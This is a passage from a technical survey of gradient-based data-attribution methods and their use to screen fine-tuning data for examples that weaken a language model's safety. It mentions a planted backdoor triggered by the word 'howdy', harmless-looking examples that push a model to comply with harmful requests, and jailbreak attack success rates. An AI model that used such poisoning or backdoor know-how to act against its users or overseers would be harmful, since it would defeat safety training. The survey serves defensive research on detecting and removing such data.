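A model with 7 billion weights has a gradient of 7 billion numbers for every example. At two bytes per number that is 14 GB, so the gradients of 10,000 candidate conversations would fill 140 TB. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution*, use this calculation to argue against storing full gradients at all. Storage is one of four costs:

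- Computing the gradients takes a forward pass through the model, which gives the loss, and a backward pass, which normally takes about twice as long.
- Storing them takes 14 GB per example.
- Approximating the Hessian is necessary because the exact one has 7 billion rows and columns and would take up about 98 million TB.
- Scoring means multiplying 7 billion pairs of numbers for each candidate and target example. Comparing 10,000 candidates with 1,000 harmful answers takes 10 million such comparisons.

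If the company with the weekly assistant has one fixed target set, it can avoid most of the storage and scoring by immediately scoring each candidate's gradient against the average target gradient, then deleting the candidate's gradient. Storing gradients matters when somebody finds a new kind of harmful answer and wants to rescore the same candidates against it. Most of the methods below suit cases like this, where many queries (target examples) arrive over time while the model stays the same.

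### Approximating the Hessian layer by layer

A language model consists mostly of linear layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. For one token, the gradient of such a layer is the outer product of two much shorter lists: the inputs $a$, and the gradient $\delta$ of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. An outer product is a table of every entry in one list times every entry in the other. K-FAC, which Martens and Grosse published in 2015, uses this structure to approximate the layer's part of the Gauss-Newton matrix:

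$$H_\ell = \mathbb{E}[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[aa^\top]\otimes\mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top] = A\otimes S$$

The symbol $\otimes$ means that each entry of the first matrix multiplies the whole second matrix. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 16.8 million weights, so $H_\ell$ has about 280 trillion entries, while $A$ and $S$ have 16.8 million each.

K-FAC ignores curvature between weights in different layers. It also replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages. For example, if $a^2$ is 1 and 4 on two tokens and $\delta^2$ is 4 and 1, the average of $a^2\delta^2$ is 4, but K-FAC estimates it as 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25.

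EK-FAC (the E stands for "eigenvalue-corrected") repairs part of the second error. It finds the directions $Q$ in which $A\otimes S$ has no cross terms, measures the mean square of the gradients along each one, and collects these values in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. To apply the inverse to a gradient $g$, a developer rotates $g$ into these directions, divides each number by its curvature plus the damping, and rotates back:

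$$(H_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1} g \;\approx\; Q(\Lambda+\lambda I)^{-1}Q^\top g$$

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to compute influence scores for models with up to 52 billion weights. The older approach solved for the inverse step by step, sometimes over thousands of steps that each took about as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC was orders of magnitude faster and about as accurate, measured against the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The scores covered only the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately, and left out the attention layers, which pass information between tokens.

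EK-FAC doesn't reduce the computation needed for gradients, and unless the gradients are stored, every new set of queries requires computing them again. Grosse and colleagues shared one pass over the training data among dozens of queries and used a keyword filter to choose which training texts to score. This filter would defeat the purpose of a safety screen, because it removes candidates that share few words with the harmful answers, and influence scores are supposed to catch those candidates.

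In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) timed EK-FAC on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights, with 233,000 training passages. Preparing the curvature estimate took 7 hours on one GPU, and scoring every passage against 487 queries took another 20 hours. A model fifty times larger would take far longer.

### Shrinking the stored gradients

A developer who stores compressed gradients can answer new queries without another pass over the data. Choe and colleagues proposed one such method, LoGra, in 2024. It multiplies each layer's gradient by a small random matrix on either side:

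$$M = P_{\text{out}}^\top\,(\nabla_W L)\,P_{\text{in}} = (\delta Y\, P_{\text{out}})^\top (X P_{\text{in}})$$

$X$ holds the layer's inputs for every token in the example, and $\delta Y$ holds the gradients with respect to its outputs. The right-hand side avoids forming the full gradient by shrinking $X$ and $\delta Y$ before multiplying them. If $P_{\text{in}}$ and $P_{\text{out}}$ each reduce 4,096 numbers to 32, a 4,096 × 4,096 gradient becomes a 32 × 32 matrix with 1,024 numbers. The two projection matrices have 262,144 entries in total, compared with the 17 billion that a single random matrix would need for the same reduction.

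Random projection preserves dot products on average but adds noise to each one, and the noise grows as the developer keeps fewer numbers. Projection also shrinks the Hessian. If $\Phi$ is the matrix whose rows are the projected gradients for one layer and $D$ is the length of each row, the curvature estimate is $\Phi^\top\Phi + \lambda I$, a $D \times D$ matrix. This is manageable when $D$ is 1,024. But for the largest layers of GPT-2 small, keeping one number in sixteen gives a $D$ of 147,456, and the matrix for one layer takes more than 80 GB.

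TrackStar, by Chang and colleagues (2024), uses the same kind of projection and a similar curvature estimate. It adds normalisation and a correction for the optimiser, and its main purpose is to trace facts to their sources.

LoRIF compresses each projected gradient further by replacing the matrix $M$ with the outer product of two lists, $M \approx uv^\top$. For the 32 × 32 matrix, this stores 64 numbers instead of 1,024. The approximation works because a gradient is a sum of outer products, one for each token, and many of them point in similar directions. The two lists kept 31% to 39% of the squared size of the gradient in OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and 55% to 74% in Apertus-70B. The discarded part could matter for a screen, because in a long conversation with one harmful passage in the middle, the largest component may come from the ordinary text around it.

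LoRIF also avoids the $D \times D$ matrix. It finds the $r$ directions $e_i$ along which the stored gradients are largest, with squared sizes $\sigma_i^2$, and computes

$$I(z,q) \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\Big[\,g_q\cdot g_z \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{r}\frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda}\,(e_i\cdot g_q)(e_i\cdot g_z)\Big]$$

The first term is plain gradient similarity, and the sum subtracts most of the part that lies along curved directions. If $\sigma_i^2$ is nine times the damping, the formula removes 90% of the contribution from direction $e_i$. It treats directions outside the sum as flat and leaves their contributions unchanged.

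Li and colleagues compared these methods on GPT-2 small after training it. They measured accuracy with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), retraining on random halves of the data:

| Method | LDS | Stored data | Time to score 487 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 2.1 GiB | 20 hours |
| LoRIF, largest setting | 0.343 | 511 GiB | 287 s |
| LoGra, largest setting | 0.312 | 575 GiB | 211 s |
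| TrackStar, largest setting | 0.262 | 575 GiB | 241 s |
| LoGra, medium setting | 0.214 | 144 GiB | 56 s |
| LoRIF, medium setting | 0.207 | 17 GiB | 26 s |
| LoRIF, smallest setting | 0.139 | 4 GiB | 3 s |
| Gradient similarity on projected gradients | 0.058 | 575 GiB | 210 s |
| Representation similarity | 0.010 | 0.3 GiB | 0.15 s |

LoRIF's medium setting is as accurate as LoGra's with about a ninth of the storage. The compression still loses a lot of accuracy. With the same projection but without the reduction to two lists, the LDS was 0.353 instead of 0.207, but the storage was 2,298 GiB. LoRIF can match LoGra with less storage because its compact format allows a larger projection, and in these tests a larger projection usually helped more than storing each matrix more exactly.

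Gradient similarity did far worse than LoGra with the same stored gradients, so the curvature correction matters here. But in the earlier tests on Llama-2 and Mistral models fine-tuned with LoRA, gradient similarity and an influence function gave nearly identical results.

Li and colleagues also scored 2.2 million fine-tuning examples with OLMo-3-7B and 3.8 million with Apertus-70B. For the 7-billion-weight model, LoRIF needed 81 GiB of storage, compared with 1,639 GiB for LoGra, and answered 1,000 queries in 36 seconds instead of 782. Computing the gradients took about 68 hours on one GPU with either method. For the 70-billion-weight model, computing them took 180 to 195 hours on two GPUs. LoRIF therefore saves storage and query time but doesn't speed up the gradient computation, which is the slowest step.

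Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs Through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, reduce each stored number to a single bit. They start by splitting the inverse Hessian between the two gradients, so that the influence score becomes an ordinary dot product:

$$g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z = (H^{-1/2}g_q)\cdot(H^{-1/2}g_z)$$

Their procedure for each layer has four steps:

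1. Rotate the gradient into EK-FAC's directions and keep the 262,144 with the most curvature.
2. Divide each number by the square root of its curvature plus damping, which applies $H^{-1/2}$.
3. Combine the results into 2,048 numbers using the directions in which a sample of training gradients vary most (principal component analysis, or PCA).
4. Store only the sign of each number, plus one scale for the whole layer, which is their average absolute value.

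Suppose the four numbers left for a tiny layer are 0.9, −0.3, 0.5 and −0.1. Their average absolute value is 0.45, so the stored version represents them as 0.45, −0.45, 0.45 and −0.45. For a query of 1, −2, 1 and 0, the exact dot product is 2.0 and the estimate is 1.8. Queries keep full precision because there are far fewer of them than training examples.

A layer with $k$ numbers takes $k/8 + 2$ bytes. The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 2 has 448 layers in this calculation, each taking 258 bytes, for a total of 115.6 KB per example instead of 62.4 GB. One-bit and 16-bit versions with the same number of coordinates agreed about equally well with EK-FAC, so keeping only the signs loses little accuracy. On GPT-2, the method had a higher LDS with 96 KB per example than LoGra, LoRIF and another compression method had with 1,536 KB.

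Discarding directions is riskier for a screen. Heo and colleagues prove that their choice of directions minimises the worst-case error over queries, averaged over training examples, and ordinary text dominates that average. In the earlier two-weight example, candidate B was more harmful because it pushed on the second weight, where the loss is nearly flat. Keeping only the high-curvature first weight would score A at 0.5 and B at 0.025, reversing the correct order. Methods for real models keep thousands of directions per layer, but a rare harmful example could still act mainly through directions that ordinary data hardly use.

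### Using only the end of the network

All of these methods still run a full backward pass for every example. Ran and colleagues avoid it by looking only at the output layer, which turns the model's last internal activations $h_t$ into a probability for every possible next token. The gradient of this layer at token $t$ is

$$\nabla_{W} L_t = r_t \otimes h_t, \qquad r_t = p_t - \mathbf{1}_{y_t}$$

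where $p_t$ is the list of predicted probabilities and $\mathbf{1}_{y_t}$ has a 1 at the correct token and 0 elsewhere. If the model gives three words probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the second is correct, then $r_t$ is (0.7, −0.8, 0.1). Both factors are available after the forward pass, so the developer never needs the backward one.

Their method, RISE, then compresses the two factors. It keeps only the entries of $r_t$ for the most probable tokens and the correct one. In their tests, 128 tokens plus the correct one preserved 99.6% of the squared size of $r_t$ with 0.24% of the vocabulary. RISE applies CountSketch to the remaining entries, which randomly assigns each one to one of a few dozen buckets, flips half the signs at random, and adds up each bucket. It also applies CountSketch to the activations, then sums the outer products of the compressed factors over all tokens.

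$r_t$ treats "cat" and "kitten" as unrelated tokens, so RISE adds a second score based on $W^\top r_t$, the difference between the average word vector the model expected and the vector of the correct word. In a small demonstration with the query "The cat is sleeping on the blanket", this score moved "Feline dozing on coverlet" from sixth to fourth of seven candidates, ahead of two sentences that merely mentioned cats and blankets.

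For OLMo-3-32B and 5,000 candidates, RISE built a 6.2 MB index in 4.3 minutes and answered a query in 64 milliseconds. TrackStar built a 1.1 GB index in 11 minutes and answered a query in 3.7 seconds. But RISE uses only the last layer and drops the Hessian. It also rescales the factors for each token to the same length, so a token the model already predicts well counts as much as one it gets badly wrong. As a result, its score measures similarity and no longer estimates how much the loss would change.

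Ran and colleagues justify using the output layer by its large gradient, up to 27.8 times the average of the layers inside the model. But the size of a layer's gradient may be a poor guide to which examples promote broad harm. Grosse and colleagues found that the most abstract patterns of influence tended to concentrate in the middle layers. The model might also link insecure code with advice to rob a bank in those layers, in which case the output layer would be a poor place to look.

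Reddy and colleagues take a middle course with SimpleLoRIF, the method behind their filtered fine-tuning dataset. It makes three changes to LoRIF's usual procedure:

- It drops the curvature correction.
- It runs the backward pass through only the last four blocks, a block being a group of layers that the model repeats many times.
- It always uses the 32 × 32 projection and the two-list compression, which leaves 64 numbers per layer.

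The score for a candidate $z$ and a target $q$ is the sum over layers

$$s(z,q) = \sum_\ell \big(u_\ell(q)\cdot u_\ell(z)\big)\big(v_\ell(q)\cdot v_\ell(z)\big)$$

which equals the dot product of the two compressed gradients without rebuilding either of them. Since the backward pass works from the output towards the input, it can stop after four blocks, and the computer needs to keep activations only for those blocks. This frees memory for larger batches. Reddy and colleagues report that stopping early made the method about 92% faster than running it through every block.

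They chose four blocks based on a test with school-style maths problems. They embedded the training and test problems, then checked whether the test problems closest to a training problem were the ones a model had newly learned to solve. The AUC was 0.65 with two blocks and 0.684 with four, and using six or eight improved it little. These AUCs are a weak signal, and a maths test may not show what the earlier layers contribute to safety.

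Reddy and colleagues say they can drop the curvature correction because they only need to rank examples, not make calibrated predictions of the change in loss. But curvature can also change the ranking, as it did for candidates A and B. In the GPT-2 comparison, leaving out the correction cut the LDS from 0.312 to 0.058, although the LDS sums scores and so depends on their sizes as well as their order. Dropping the correction seems reasonable for SimpleLoRIF because the filtered data gave safer models, but needing only a ranking isn't enough to show that the correction is unnecessary.

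Embedding the 939,343 examples of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning dataset, took 1 hour and 1 minute on eight H100 GPUs, or about 0.03 GPU-seconds per example. The embedding model was Qwen 3 0.6B, which is smaller than all the models trained later in the paper. At 64 numbers per layer for each example, the dataset needs about 60 million numbers per layer, or 240 MB at four bytes each. The paper doesn't give the number of layers it embeds. A Qwen 3 block has seven linear layers, so if the method uses all seven in each of the last four blocks, it embeds 28 layers and needs about 6.7 GB. Storing the full 32 × 32 matrices for those layers would take 108 GB. Storing full gradients for the same model would take over 1,100 TB at two bytes per number.

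### Fitting subsets instead of computing gradients

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, replace gradients with many small learned adjustments to a frozen model. They divide the training examples into $K$ overlapping subsets and learn one adjustment, or steering operator, for each subset. For an input $x$, the adjusted output scores are

$$\tilde o_k(x) = o_x + B(h_x)\,a_k$$

where $o_x$ holds the original scores for every possible next token, $h_x$ the activations at one layer, $B$ a small network shared by all subsets, and $a_k$ a matrix for subset $k$. Training makes each adjustment improve the predictions on its own subset while leaving predictions on other examples alone. A third training goal encourages the effects of the subsets to add up.

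To score the training examples against a target, a developer applies each adjustment and records how much the loss on the target falls. This gives $K$ measurements for perhaps millions of examples. STRIDE recovers the individual scores by assuming that only a few examples matter for any one target. Suppose just one of seven conversations matters, and each of them belongs to a different combination of three subsets. If the first and third adjustments lower the loss and the second doesn't, the conversation responsible is the one that belongs to the first and third subsets only. In general the method looks for the scores $w$ that solve

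$$\min_{w}\; \tfrac12\lVert y - Mw\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

Here $y$ contains the measurements, and $M$ has a 1 wherever an example belongs to a subset. The last term penalises solutions with many non-zero scores, and its $\lambda$ is unrelated to damping. In the team's largest setting, 1,000 subsets cover about 11.4 million examples. According to their theory, about 617 measurements, up to a constant factor, would be enough to find 50 influential examples.

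Dagli and colleagues report that their method had the highest linear datamodeling score (LDS) of those they compared for tracing a model's output to its pretraining data, and that it ran more than twelve times faster. Their introduction says the method's operators are fitted to the responses of retrained models, but the method section says training them requires no retrained models. The operators therefore imitate retraining by fitting each subset directly, and their accuracy depends on how well a small shift in the outputs can stand in for a change in the weights.

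A company could fit the operators to this week's candidates without updating the assistant, so the method could in principle be used before training. It is better suited to finding a few planted conversations than to screening data like Alpaca, where many harmless-looking examples may each do a little damage. The penalty on non-zero scores would push most of their scores to zero.

### The yardsticks behind the accuracy figures

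Retraining a large model hundreds of times is too expensive, so researchers test against retraining on small models and use substitutes on large ones:

| Method | Test against retraining | Test on larger models |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | GPT-2 small, by Li and colleagues | agreement with the PBRF |
| LoGra, TrackStar and LoRIF | GPT-2 small | one training step on the top-ranked examples |
| One-bit projection | GPT-2 | agreement with EK-FAC's rankings, up to 32 billion weights |
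| RISE | none on individual examples or random subsets | finding labelled examples, and training on selected data |
| STRIDE | LDS, in experiments mostly on models of 286 million to 1.38 billion weights | worked examples of traced answers |
| SimpleLoRIF | which maths problems a model newly solved | attacks on models trained on filtered data |

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of individual effects in another experiment with GPT-2 small. They took 1,024 training passages, chose 50 at random, and retrained the model without each one in turn. They repeated this with 50 random seeds to average out noise, for 2,550 training runs in total. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGra. These are much better than chance, but a screen with this accuracy would put many examples in the wrong order. The test also removed passages the model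 had already trained on.

To compute the tail-patch score, a developer trains the model for one step on the examples a method ranks highest for a query, then measures how much more probable the target answer becomes. The gain for OLMo-3-7B was 0.55% with LoGra and 0.99% with a large LoRIF setting that used less than half the storage. The score is close to the measurement needed for screening, and a developer could compute it for candidates the model has never seen. But it covers only the top of the ranking, so it can't show how many harmful examples the method ranked too low.

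Agreement with EK-FAC measures only how much a method loses by compressing. Heo and colleagues defend using this agreement as a substitute for retraining because, across 28 configurations on GPT-2, the methods that agreed best with EK-FAC also tended to have the highest LDS (a rank correlation of 0.95 for the top 20 examples). But in Li and colleagues' tests, EK-FAC's LDS on GPT-2 small was only 0.394. A compressed method that matched EK-FAC perfectly on a 32-billion-weight model would make the same errors as EK-FAC, and nobody has measured those errors at that size by retraining.

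The main test of RISE used labelled examples, in which the right answers were documents containing the word "howdy", the trigger of a planted backdoor. RISE ranked the candidates almost equally well before and after fine-tuning, which is encouraging for screening before an update. Over three tasks with a 6.9-billion-weight model, its average AUPRC was 0.912, and the before and after figures were within 0.012 of that average. But harmful examples are much rarer in practice than in these small pools. When Ran and colleagues added a million web documents and scored everything with a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, only 5.9% of the ten highest-ranked documents contained the trigger, compared with 3.0% for keyword search with BM25.

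RISE also did well in a test that used training. Before any training on the data, OLMo-3-32B scored 50,000 documents, of which 10% were good text and the rest junk. Of the 5,000 that RISE ranked highest, 87.6% were good, compared with 65.1% for TrackStar and 63.8% for BM25. A small model trained on RISE's selection also did best on new good text. Separating clean prose from web junk is much easier than finding a harmless-looking conversation that weakens refusals.

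Methods can rank in the opposite order when the evaluation measure changes. Representation similarity was clearly the best at finding harmful pairs or backdoor triggers in the data for Llama-2 and Mistral, but it had the lowest linear datamodeling score (LDS) of all the methods, 0.010, in Li and colleagues' comparison with retraining.

### Which costs return with every update

Li and colleagues describe the work of computing and storing gradients as a cost that developers pay once for a fixed model. A model that keeps learning has new weights after every update, and this changes the calculation:

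| Work | Repeat after each update? |
|---|---|
| Random projection matrices and CountSketch buckets | no |
| Gradients of the candidates | yes, though most candidates are new each week anyway |
| Gradients of the target set | yes |
| Curvature estimate, including EK-FAC's directions | yes |
| PCA directions for one-bit storage | yes |
| STRIDE's steering operators | yes |

Li and colleagues' measurements for OLMo-3-7B imply about 0.11 seconds per example on one GPU, with each example cut off at 1,024 tokens. At that rate, computing gradients for 10,000 new conversations takes about 19 minutes. Recomputing gradients for a target set the size of Reddy and colleagues', which had 43,469 unsafe answers, would take about 80 minutes. Estimating curvature from another 10,000 conversations, as Heo and colleagues do, would add at least 19 minutes. The whole screen takes roughly two GPU-hours a week,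 most of it spent on the target set, which the company could shrink.

For a model of this size, gradient scoring is practical for a weekly batch of 10,000 conversations, and the company doesn't need to store anything. Long conversations would take more time, and cutting them short would leave harmful passages near the end unscored. By contrast, Li and colleagues needed more than a week to score millions of examples with a 70-billion-weight model.

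Compression helps the company less than it helps a researcher studying one finished model. For OLMo-3-7B, the larger LoRIF setting takes four hours longer to prepare than LoGra and makes up the time after about 46 batches of 1,000 queries. For Apertus-70B, the break-even point is 25 or 295 batches, depending on the setting. A company that screens once a week against one target set would not reach the break-even point before the weights changed again.

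One-bit storage has a similar problem. For the 32-billion-weight model, the PCA matrices that all examples share take up 481 GB, about 400 times as much as the 1.2 GB of one-bit gradients they compress for 10,000 conversations. Keeping 256 numbers per layer instead of 2,048 reduces the matrices to about 60 GB, but the company would still have to recompute them after each update unless it reused last week's curvature estimate and PCA directions. It could do that if it checked occasionally that the ranking stayed roughly the same.

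Using a small model that never changes avoids this repeated computation. Reddy and colleagues used Qwen 3 0.6B to filter data for other models, and its stored embeddings remain valid however often those models are retrained. At their speed, 10,000 conversations would take about five minutes on one GPU, and the company would embed its target set only once. However, the scores would measure each conversation's effect on the small model, and Ran and colleagues warn that a stand-in's gradients may not match those of the real model. The mismatch could grow as the assistant moves further from its starting point each week.

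## Filtering fine-tuning data against examples of unsafe behaviour

Scoring 10,000 conversations takes minutes or hours of computing, so cost is no longer the main objection to an influence-based screen. The next question is whether removing the top-scoring examples makes a model safer. Researchers usually test this in five steps:

1. Collect a target set of unsafe behaviour, such as harmful requests with answers that comply.
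2. Score each candidate by how well its gradient matches the gradients of the target set.
3. Remove the highest-scoring candidates.
4. Train a model on the rest.
5. Measure how often the model gives harmful answers and how well it still does ordinary tasks.

The result of filtering means little without comparisons to other models. A model trained on all the data shows whether filtering helped. A model trained after removing the same number of random examples shows whether the gain came from the scores or from training on less data. A model trained on data screened by a content filter shows whether using gradients improved on that filter. Few studies include all three.

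### From picking harmful examples to removing them

The method began as a way to find damaging data, not to remove it. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson scored harmless instruction data with gradients taken at the start of fine-tuning, so theirs was a before-training test. Their score compares each example with two target sets:

$$s(z) = g(z)\cdot \bar g_{\text{harm}} \;-\; g(z)\cdot \bar g_{\text{safe}}$$

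Here $\bar g_{\text{harm}}$ is the average gradient on harmful requests with complying answers, and $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ is the average gradient on the same requests with refusals. Subtracting $\bar g_{\text{safe}}$ cancels what the two averages have in common. Suppose the averages are (2, 1) and (2, −1), where the first component reflects the subject of the request and the second reflects whether the answer complies. A candidate with the gradient (3, 0) has a dot product of 6 with both averages, so it scores 0. A candidate with the gradient (0.5, 1) has a dot product of only 2 with the harmful average and 0 with the safe average, so it scores 2.

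Fine-tuning on the 100 highest-scoring examples raised compliance with harmful requests above 70%, about as much as fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples did. He, Xia and Henderson had to know in advance that the danger was compliance with harmful requests, and they needed examples of both complying and refusing.

Finding 100 bad examples is easier than building a filter, because a filter also has to catch the rest. If thousands of harmless-looking examples do similar damage, removing the worst 100 will change little. Li and colleagues, who use activations in selected layers to identify examples that degrade safety, did test removal and found that the model lost less of its safety during fine-tuning.

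### Finding a few unsafe conversations among thousands

Pan and colleagues looked for openly unsafe examples hidden in ordinary conversations, using a small set of similar examples as the target. They scored the examples with a model that had already trained on them. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and chatbots, their method had an AUPRC of 52.0%, against 44.5% for Wildguard, a language model trained to classify harmful content. On XSTest-Response, a set of answers to risky-sounding requests, Wildguard did better, at 85.9% against 74.1%. Wildguard's developers also built XSTest-Response, which may have favoured their classifier.

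Pan and colleagues report that under 0.025% of the examples were unsafe, but their counts, 97 in about 41,800, give 0.23%, about ten times the reported figure. The task was still hard, because a random ranking would have an AUPRC of only about 0.2%.

A revised version of the paper appeared in 2026 as *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*. It argues that only some tokens in an unsafe target text make it unsafe, and that the many neutral ones, such as stop words and harmless facts, add noise to the comparison. The new method tries to remove this noise.

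Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of test into a benchmark, *DATE-LM*. They hid 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, 66 from XSTest-Response or 70 from JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests, among 10,000 ordinary conversations. The target sets contained 10 to 30 further examples from the same source as the hidden ones. The developer in this test therefore knows the kind of harm and has samples in the same style, which a developer running a real screen may lack. The scores again came from models that had trained on the mixture.

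In a second version of the test, the team added 66 to 121 examples in which the model refuses a harmful request. Developers often include such refusals in fine-tuning data to keep a model safe, so a good filter should leave them in. The table gives the AUPRC averaged over the three sources:

| Method | Without refusals | With refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Wildguard (classifier) | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B (classifier) | 0.782 | 0.766 |
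| OpenAI Moderation (classifier) | 0.269 | 0.253 |
| Representation similarity, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.759 | 0.597 |
| LESS, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.695 | 0.481 |
| EK-FAC influence function, Llama 3.2 1B | 0.609 | 0.334 |
| Representation similarity, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| LESS, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Gradient dot product, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.371 | 0.234 |

Adding about a hundred refusals barely affected the classifiers but cut the other scores by 21% to 45%. Jiao and colleagues found that many of the 100 top-ranked examples for the smaller Llama model were refusals. They attribute this to the refusals' style, which resembles that of the unsafe examples even though the intent is the opposite. The score of He, Xia and Henderson subtracts the gradient of refusals, but none of the scores in the table does, so part of the drop may be avoidable.

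The choice of target text mattered even more. The benchmark uses written examples of unsafe answers as targets. When the team instead used unsafe answers from the fine-tuned Pythia-1B model, the AUPRC of LESS fell from 1.000 to 0.002 on JailbreakBench and from 0.724 to 0.006 on XSTest-Response. A random ranking would score about 0.007 on both. Jiao and colleagues attribute the drop to noise in the gradients of the model's own answers. The result is encouraging for screening before an update, when there is no misbehaving model to take answers from, but only if the written examples resemble the harm that later appears.

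Scoring was much slower than in the fastest implementations. With Llama 3.1 8B on one A6000 GPU, it took 8 hours for the gradient dot product and 9 hours for LESS. Fine-tuning the same model took 24 hours. Scoring took roughly 2.9 seconds per example, about 25 times as long as LoRIF took on a model of similar size. EK-FAC took 12 hours on the 1-billion-weight Llama, and the team couldn't run it on the 8B model.

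The benchmark also tested LESS on choosing data to teach a skill, the task Xia and colleagues designed it for. Llama 3.1 8B models fine-tuned on 10,000 examples LESS selected from a pool of 200,000 scored 60.0% on a general knowledge test, 59.5% on school maths and 64.2% on reasoning. Models fine-tuned on random selections averaged 60.2%, 59.6% and 65.6%. Jiao and colleagues used gradients from a single checkpoint instead of several, which may have weakened the method.

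### Whether the retrained models were safer

A good ranking matters only if removing the top examples changes the model. Jiao and colleagues removed the top 30 examples from the data without added refusals and fine-tuned again. GPT-4o graded the answers, and the table gives the ASR for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training data | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and unsafe examples | 40.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
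| Without Wildguard's top 30 | 27.3% | 86.0% | 58.7% |
| Without representation similarity's top 30 | 29.3% | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Without LESS's top 30 | 22.7% | 72.0% | 55.3% |
| Ordinary examples only | 32.0% | 62.0% | 56.0% |

LESS gave the lowest attack success rate of the three filters in every column, although Wildguard ranked the unsafe examples much better. This may be because LESS picks the unsafe examples that do the most damage rather than those that look worst, as a classifier does. Pan and colleagues had found the same pattern earlier, but they tested the retrained models on only 20 prompts.

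Chance could also explain much of the table. Representation similarity ranked the JailbreakBench examples almost perfectly, with an AUPRC of 0.980, so nearly all of its top 30 must have been unsafe. Yet removing them raised the ASR from 60% to 74%, which seems unlikely to be a real effect. On ToxicChat, removing 30 of the 97 unsafe examples gave a safer model than leaving out all 97. The XSTest-Response figures are all multiples of 2%, as they would be if each model answered ten prompts five times. The averages are over repeated answers from each model, not repeated training runs.

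### Toxic words in long documents

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, studied toxic language, such as insults and threats, in text from the web. They trained Pythia-160M from scratch on a billion tokens, then used the trained model and EK-FAC to score every document against examples of toxic text. Removing the highest-scoring documents, up to 10% of the total, and retraining reduced toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of the documents reduced it by 33%, but made the model 21% worse at predicting text and 13% worse on a word-completion test. This was pre-training, not fine-tuning, but any screen that gives each candidate a single score could have the same problem.

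They suggest two reasons. High-scoring documents often contain common tokens, such as punctuation and "the", that are unrelated to toxicity. Long documents also tend to be mostly harmless, so a few toxic words have little effect on the total. For example, a 200-token forum post might contain a three-token insult that scores 5 per token, while the other 197 tokens score −0.05 each, for a total of 5.15. A bland post in which all 200 tokens score 0.03 would total 6 and rank higher.

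Their method therefore scores each token separately. For token $j$ of a document, the score is

$$S_j = (\bar g_{\text{tox}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top H^{-1} g_j$$

where $g_j$ is the gradient of the loss on that token alone, and the bars mark average gradients on toxic and non-toxic text. The subtraction cancels common tokens in the same way as subtracting refusals. The method marks the top 1% of tokens as suspicious and ranks documents by how many they contain and how high those score. It then works down this ranking, selecting the suspicious tokens and the ones next to them until it has taken 2% of all tokens. Choosing the highest-scoring tokens without ranking the documents did not work.

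The developers then keep the documents but change the training loss so that the model learns to make the selected tokens less likely. They measured toxicity by generating 25 continuations of each prompt, taking the highest score from the toxicity classifier Detoxify, and averaging over prompts. On this 0-to-1 scale, Pythia-1B scored 0.585 after ordinary training and 0.118 with the new method. Removing documents that contained banned words gave 0.458, and removing documents that Detoxify rated as toxic gave 0.375.

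These comparisons don't show that influence scores find toxic text better than a classifier does, because the filters remove text while the new method trains against it. When both approaches removed whole documents, the classifier did better. Filtering with Detoxify cut Pythia-160M's toxicity by 39%, from 0.557 to 0.339, and slightly improved its text prediction.

In this setting, the method also raised Pythia-1B's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, from 18.7 to 22.2, and lowered its accuracy on the word-completion test from 50.9% to 46.4%. Both effects were much smaller when Coalson and colleagues used the method to fine-tune a finished model on up to 800 million more tokens. Toxicity then fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9, while perplexity rose by at most 0.5% and accuracy fell by at most 1.4%.

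Two findings would help a company that screens every week. First, small models scored the data nearly as well as large ones, and swapping the scoring model changed toxicity by at most 0.044. Scoring a billion tokens on one H100 GPU takes 145 hours with Llama 3.2 1B, but 7.5 hours with Pythia-160M and some other speedups. Second, the company can score only the newly added data each time. However, the scoring models had already trained on the same collection of web text. The team also had to know the behaviour in some detail, since it used about 10,000 toxic examples, selected with the same classifier it later used for grading.

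### Removing a fifth of Tulu 3

In the largest test, which took place before training, Reddy and colleagues wanted to remove safety-degrading examples from the roughly 940,000 in Tulu 3. Their target set was the unsafe answers in SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful requests with safe and unsafe responses. They had to know in advance what behaviour to look for, but that behaviour was broad, since SafeRLHF covers many kinds of harm.

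They embedded both datasets using SimpleLoRIF with a Qwen 3 0.6B model that they had not fine-tuned for the purpose. They clustered the unsafe answers to avoid averaging different kinds of harm together, and matched each training example to its closest cluster. Then they removed the 20% of training examples with the highest scores, about 188,000, and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

They then fine-tuned Qwen 3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B, Olmo 2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B on SafeTulu. For comparison, they also trained on all of Tulu 3 and on three versions with 20% removed, either at random, by a language-model judge (Qwen 3 8B with a written safety scale), or by the harm-minus-refusal score of He, Xia and Henderson. They trained every version with three random seeds.

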